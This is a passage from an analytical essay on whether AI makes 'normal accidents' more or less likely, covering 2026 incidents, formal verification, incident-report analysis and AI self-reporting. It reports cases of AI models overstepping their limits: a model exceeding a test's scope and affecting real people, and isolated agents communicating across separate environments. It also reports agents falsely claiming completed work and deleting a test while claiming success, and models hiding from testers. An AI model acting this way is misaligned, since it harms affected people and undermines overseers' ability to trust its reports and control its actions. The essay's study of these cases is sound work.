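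Analysts may have had little time for checking at a rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, but many can work at once, so the rate is not enough to work out how long anyone spent on the school. The press accounts also fit different explanations. Outdated intelligence suggests ignorance if nobody had newer information, and a structural cause if somebody had it but it never reached the people choosing targets. Ignored warnings suggest negligence. Until investigators publish what each person and each program contributed, Minab cannot count as evidence for or against the idea that AI makes normal accidents more likely.

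### Negligence or misaligned models

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have two other possible explanations besides the structural one. One is ordinary negligence. Ross McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face intrusion more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker, and argued that 30-year-old security principles still determine the outcome. He saw the same lessons in Anthropic's incidents. On this view, AI has added little, and companies mostly need to do what careful companies already do.

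The evidence about internet access and missed warnings supports McKerchar. It does not rule out a structural explanation, since organizations often neglect precautions because of how they divide responsibility. But a defender of Perrow would have to show that the same incidents would have happened even with careful staff, and nobody has shown this for any of the 2026 cases.

The other explanation is that the models were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals or used methods that their developers did not want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI wrongly treats its problem as "mostly prosaic". However, OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has sections on misalignment in training and on difficult tasks without a safe exit, as well as on gaps in the company's safeguards.

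Anthropic also calls Claude's actions in the four incidents misaligned. When its researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of harm. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation therefore cannot fully explain Claude's actions. Anthropic adds that the models never strayed from the exercise, never concealed anything and sometimes tried to stop.

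Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute support the same reading. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so a mistaken connection was not to blame.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that such models have not turned against anyone. They think language models continue whatever storyline they are given and can't reassess whether it still makes sense. If so, the models are closer to a faulty part with a known weakness than to a disloyal employee, and a resulting accident looks more like one of Perrow's component failures.

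Misalignment does not fit neatly under ignorance, incentives or structure, because those categories assume that people operate the system. Anthropic says most of the actions in its October report were "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The nearest human equivalent is production pressure, though here the pressure comes from training rather than a deadline. A developer could reduce it by rewarding models for stopping, much like correcting a bad incentive.

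Misaligned agents would also weaken Perrow's main remedy, which is to divide a system into separate sections. This works in an industrial plant because equipment such as valves can't try to get around the divisions. OpenAI had put its agents in separate environments, but they still found a way to communicate.

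## How AI-run systems could make such accidents less likely

AI could also reduce some of the dangers of complex systems. It could search more combinations of failures than engineers can, and connect warnings held in separate departments. AI models have no careers to protect, so they might report mistakes that people would hide. Their labour is also cheap, so organizations could afford more slack, simpler designs and more emergency rehearsals. The evidence is strongest for AI's ability to search for combinations of failures.

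### Searching for dangerous combinations

Checking every group of three parts in a 1,000-part plant would take one engineer nearly 1,400 years. Ten thousand AI agents working around the clock at the same pace would need about 12 days, but checking groups of four would still take them almost eight years. The search would also give engineers many false alarms to investigate, about 16,600 if the agents wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 groups of three.

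In formal verification, engineers state a property, such as "this program never crashes", and prove mathematically that it holds for every possible input, instead of checking cases one at a time. This used to be extremely slow. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, covers about 8,700 lines of code and took experts years.

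Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Claude proved that these programs would not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

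People can accept the result without trusting Claude's reasoning. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is not a language model, so it doesn't share the errors that models tend to have in common.

The guarantee covers only those test programs, running on a mathematical model of one type of computer. It does not extend to every use of the libraries. The programs are also single-threaded, meaning they do one thing at a time, so the proofs leave out the problems that arise when several parts run at once, which are closer to the interactions Perrow worried about.

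### Proofs of the wrong property

A proof shows only that a component meets its specification. The software on the Mars Polar Lander met its specification, so Claude could have proved it correct and the spacecraft would still have crashed.

Something similar happened on a small scale with lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. A programmer who writes at kirancodes.me had a Claude agent attack it over a weekend, with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the program itself, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in the runtime, the underlying software that the program needs to run.

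AI can write both proofs and specifications, but it is less reliable at writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, cite tests in which leading models' specifications scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but only about 46 percent on matching the real code. When researchers asked Claude to describe one widely used program, it mostly reproduced the textbook design that the program was based on.

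A proof can be valid but useless. In one example, researchers gave a model the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 45.) When translating the statement for the proof checker, the model added the condition that *x* must be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. Training that rewards a model for finishing proofs could encourage it to add such conditions.

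AI may also help to find unwritten rules for how software should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks such rules, usually without crashing or setting off automated tests. It compares four ways of using language models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. The Mars lander needed something closer to this, because its specification did not require the software to ignore a false signal from the legs.

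AI search can prevent normal accidents only if someone identifies the dangerous states of the whole system, including its equipment and operators, and the model that the AI searches matches the real system. Both conditions are much easier to meet for a software library than for a nuclear plant.

### Reading every incident report

If each comparison took a minute, 10,000 AI agents would need less than four hours to compare every pair of reports that the NRC received in a year before Three Mile Island. If they wrongly linked one pair in 10,000, the NRC would have about 200 false leads a year, which a small office could follow up.

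Published tests mostly involve the easier task of analysing one report at a time. In *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model look for medication errors in Swedish incident reports. On 200 reports, it agreed with expert pharmacists 96 percent of the time about whether a medication error had occurred, and 76.5 percent of the time about its type. In an early version, agreement with existing labels was only about 50 percent, because the model had learned from examples that more than 500 people had labelled inconsistently. It did better once the researchers gave it explicit rules, including some that experienced pharmacists had never written down.

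Finding causes is harder than sorting reports. Wang, De Ornelas and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, asked four models to explain 19 radiotherapy incidents. On average, the models found between 69 and 80 percent of the causes that experts had listed. Their answers contained invented or inaccurate details in 11 to 61 percent of cases, depending on the model. One of the incidents was a routine alert in which nothing had gone wrong. One model declined to analyse it, but the other three offered root causes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better, but the researchers still want experts to check every conclusion.

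Similar work has begun in aviation. *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis* (2025) trains a model to classify the human errors in American accident reports.

An AI can only connect facts that somebody has recorded. Krifors and colleagues cite an estimate that reporting systems capture about 1 percent of medication errors in hospitals. *A pathway from fragmentation to interoperability through standards-based enterprise architecture* states that only 60 percent of health facilities take part in incident reporting. People also do not report what they consider routine, as happened at Alaska Airlines.

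AI could therefore make such accidents less likely only if the important facts are in records it is allowed to read and its warnings reach someone able and willing to act. Both conditions might have held at Three Mile Island, because Michelson and Dunn had described the danger in writing and the operators had every reason to listen. At Fukushima, AI would probably have changed little, because TEPCO's own engineers had already calculated how high a tsunami could be.

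### Whether models report their own mistakes

Training can reward an AI model for concealment even though the model has no job or promotion to lose. If the people or programs that grade its work rely on the model's own account, they may score a false claim of success as highly as a real success.

*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 leading agents on reviewing collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that opened every file.

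Severe cases are rarer in ordinary use. Selena Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real sessions. One agent deleted a test it could not convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests. This rate is not directly comparable to the one from NolanSmyth and colleagues, who counted any unreported gap in a long and tedious task.

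Coding agents sometimes admit that they reported their work falsely. Dongmei Zhang (2026) studied these admitted false reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* and found that they most often overstated success. Users needed an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with a false report.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to admit when they break instructions or take shortcuts. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession", which is rewarded only for honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that a model that reports itself also keeps any reward it gained by misbehaving. The model therefore loses no reward by confessing, while human workers can rarely be sure that a confession won't hurt them.

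OpenAI says that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", according to Quartz. That would still help an organization learn from near misses. But a model cannot confess to a mistake it has not noticed, and the method has not ended concealment. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed more cases of models fabricating information and hiding from testers (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

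AI staff would report failures freely only if their training never rewarded a false claim of success more than an honest report of failure. Until developers achieve that, detailed logs are probably a better safeguard than trusting AI staff to be honest. NolanSmyth and colleagues caught the agents' false reports by comparing them with complete records of what the agents had done, and few employers have such records of their human staff.

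### Where the savings go

If AI makes labour cheaper, organizations could afford safety work they now skip, such as the hazard analysis left unfinished at the Longford gas plant. Hospitals can use a similar method to list in advance how each step of a radiation treatment could fail. Wang and colleagues call this method highly effective but say it takes a lot of experts' time, and they think AI could help. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) uses a language model to turn aviation incident reports into descriptions of possible hazards. Crews could also use these descriptions in rehearsals.

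The savings may go into speed instead. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes a pattern that the human-factors researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker identified in organizations that introduced advanced but opaque technology. The technology lets people do more, so others expect more of them. It also brings complications, which workers handle with improvised fixes their managers do not see. Eventually something happens that the fixes cannot handle, and people who thought the system was running smoothly blame human error.

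On this account, automation moves human work instead of simply removing it. Allspaw applies the pattern to programmers, who used to write code and now review what AI has written, which is harder because they cannot follow the reasoning behind it. Suppose a team reviews 20 changes a week and spends two hours on each. If AI raises the number to 100 and the team stays the same size, each change gets 24 minutes. Allspaw's AI examples are hypothetical, but there is some direct evidence that supervision becomes a job of its own. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) had to stop an agent and undo changes it had already made by the time the user noticed.

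AI can also introduce new points of failure. Allspaw expects that engineers who have always had an AI assistant during emergencies will never learn the system well enough to notice when the assistant is wrong. The physician Richard Cook warns more generally in *How Complex Systems Fail* that technology adopted to eliminate frequent, minor failures can create rare, severe ones. A company could then have fewer accidents but a higher risk of catastrophe.

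Cheap AI labour will give organizations more slack only if they set aside some of the savings before rising targets use them up. Error budgets at large internet firms show that a company can make such a commitment, at least when reliability is in its long-term interest.

### People and AI as one organization

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, proposed that wherever AI could cause a catastrophe, people and AI together should form a high-reliability organization. He drew on five habits that later researchers in the Berkeley tradition had described:

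- Preoccupation with failure: people study every near miss, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- Reluctance to simplify: people with different expertise offer competing explanations of the same event.
- Sensitivity to operations: a small group always knows the current state of the system.
- Commitment to resilience: teams practise improvising together.
- Flexible structure: anyone can halt operations, and news of a problem spreads widely instead of following a fixed path.

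Dietterich proposes AI that would monitor itself, its human colleagues and its surroundings for anomalies, and send each problem to the person best able to solve it. It would combine several different models to reduce the effect of any one model's errors. It would also check the human team for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations if it found them.

Some of this is harder than it looked in 2018. Different models share many of their errors, and AI agents do not automatically stay vigilant. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in office jobs, agents failed 573 checks because they waited past a known deadline and 450 because they signed off hours before their shift ended.

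The power to halt operations helps only where stopping is safe, as it usually was on the aircraft carriers. False alarms are another problem. Suppose one day in 1,000 is dangerous, and the AI halts work on 99 percent of dangerous days and 1 percent of safe ones. About ten of every eleven halts would be unnecessary, and managers with a schedule to keep would be tempted to switch the AI off.

Dietterich saw the same problem in face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used it to find 234 wanted people, but it also gave 2,451 false alarms. Officers could still use such a system well if they had time to check each alarm, but not while facing somebody who may be armed. Dietterich therefore opposed using AI anywhere that the organization around it cannot be highly reliable. This is his most useful advice because it does not depend on better AI, and it is close to Perrow's view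 that some systems should not exist.

Following that advice requires finding out how reliable an organization is. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that safety audits of organizations "are not common" in AI, though it gives no count. It also says that most safety failures come partly from how organizations identify and handle risks, and not only from flaws in the technology. A company that discovers worrying behaviour in a model may act on it quickly or play it down to protect other priorities.

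Bengio and colleagues add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. That fits the negligence and incentive explanations better than Perrow's. But they also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle to understand the oversight, which would add complexity to the part of the system meant to catch errors. An auditor could at least establish who has the authority to stop a test, which is still unclear for the Hugging Face intrusion.
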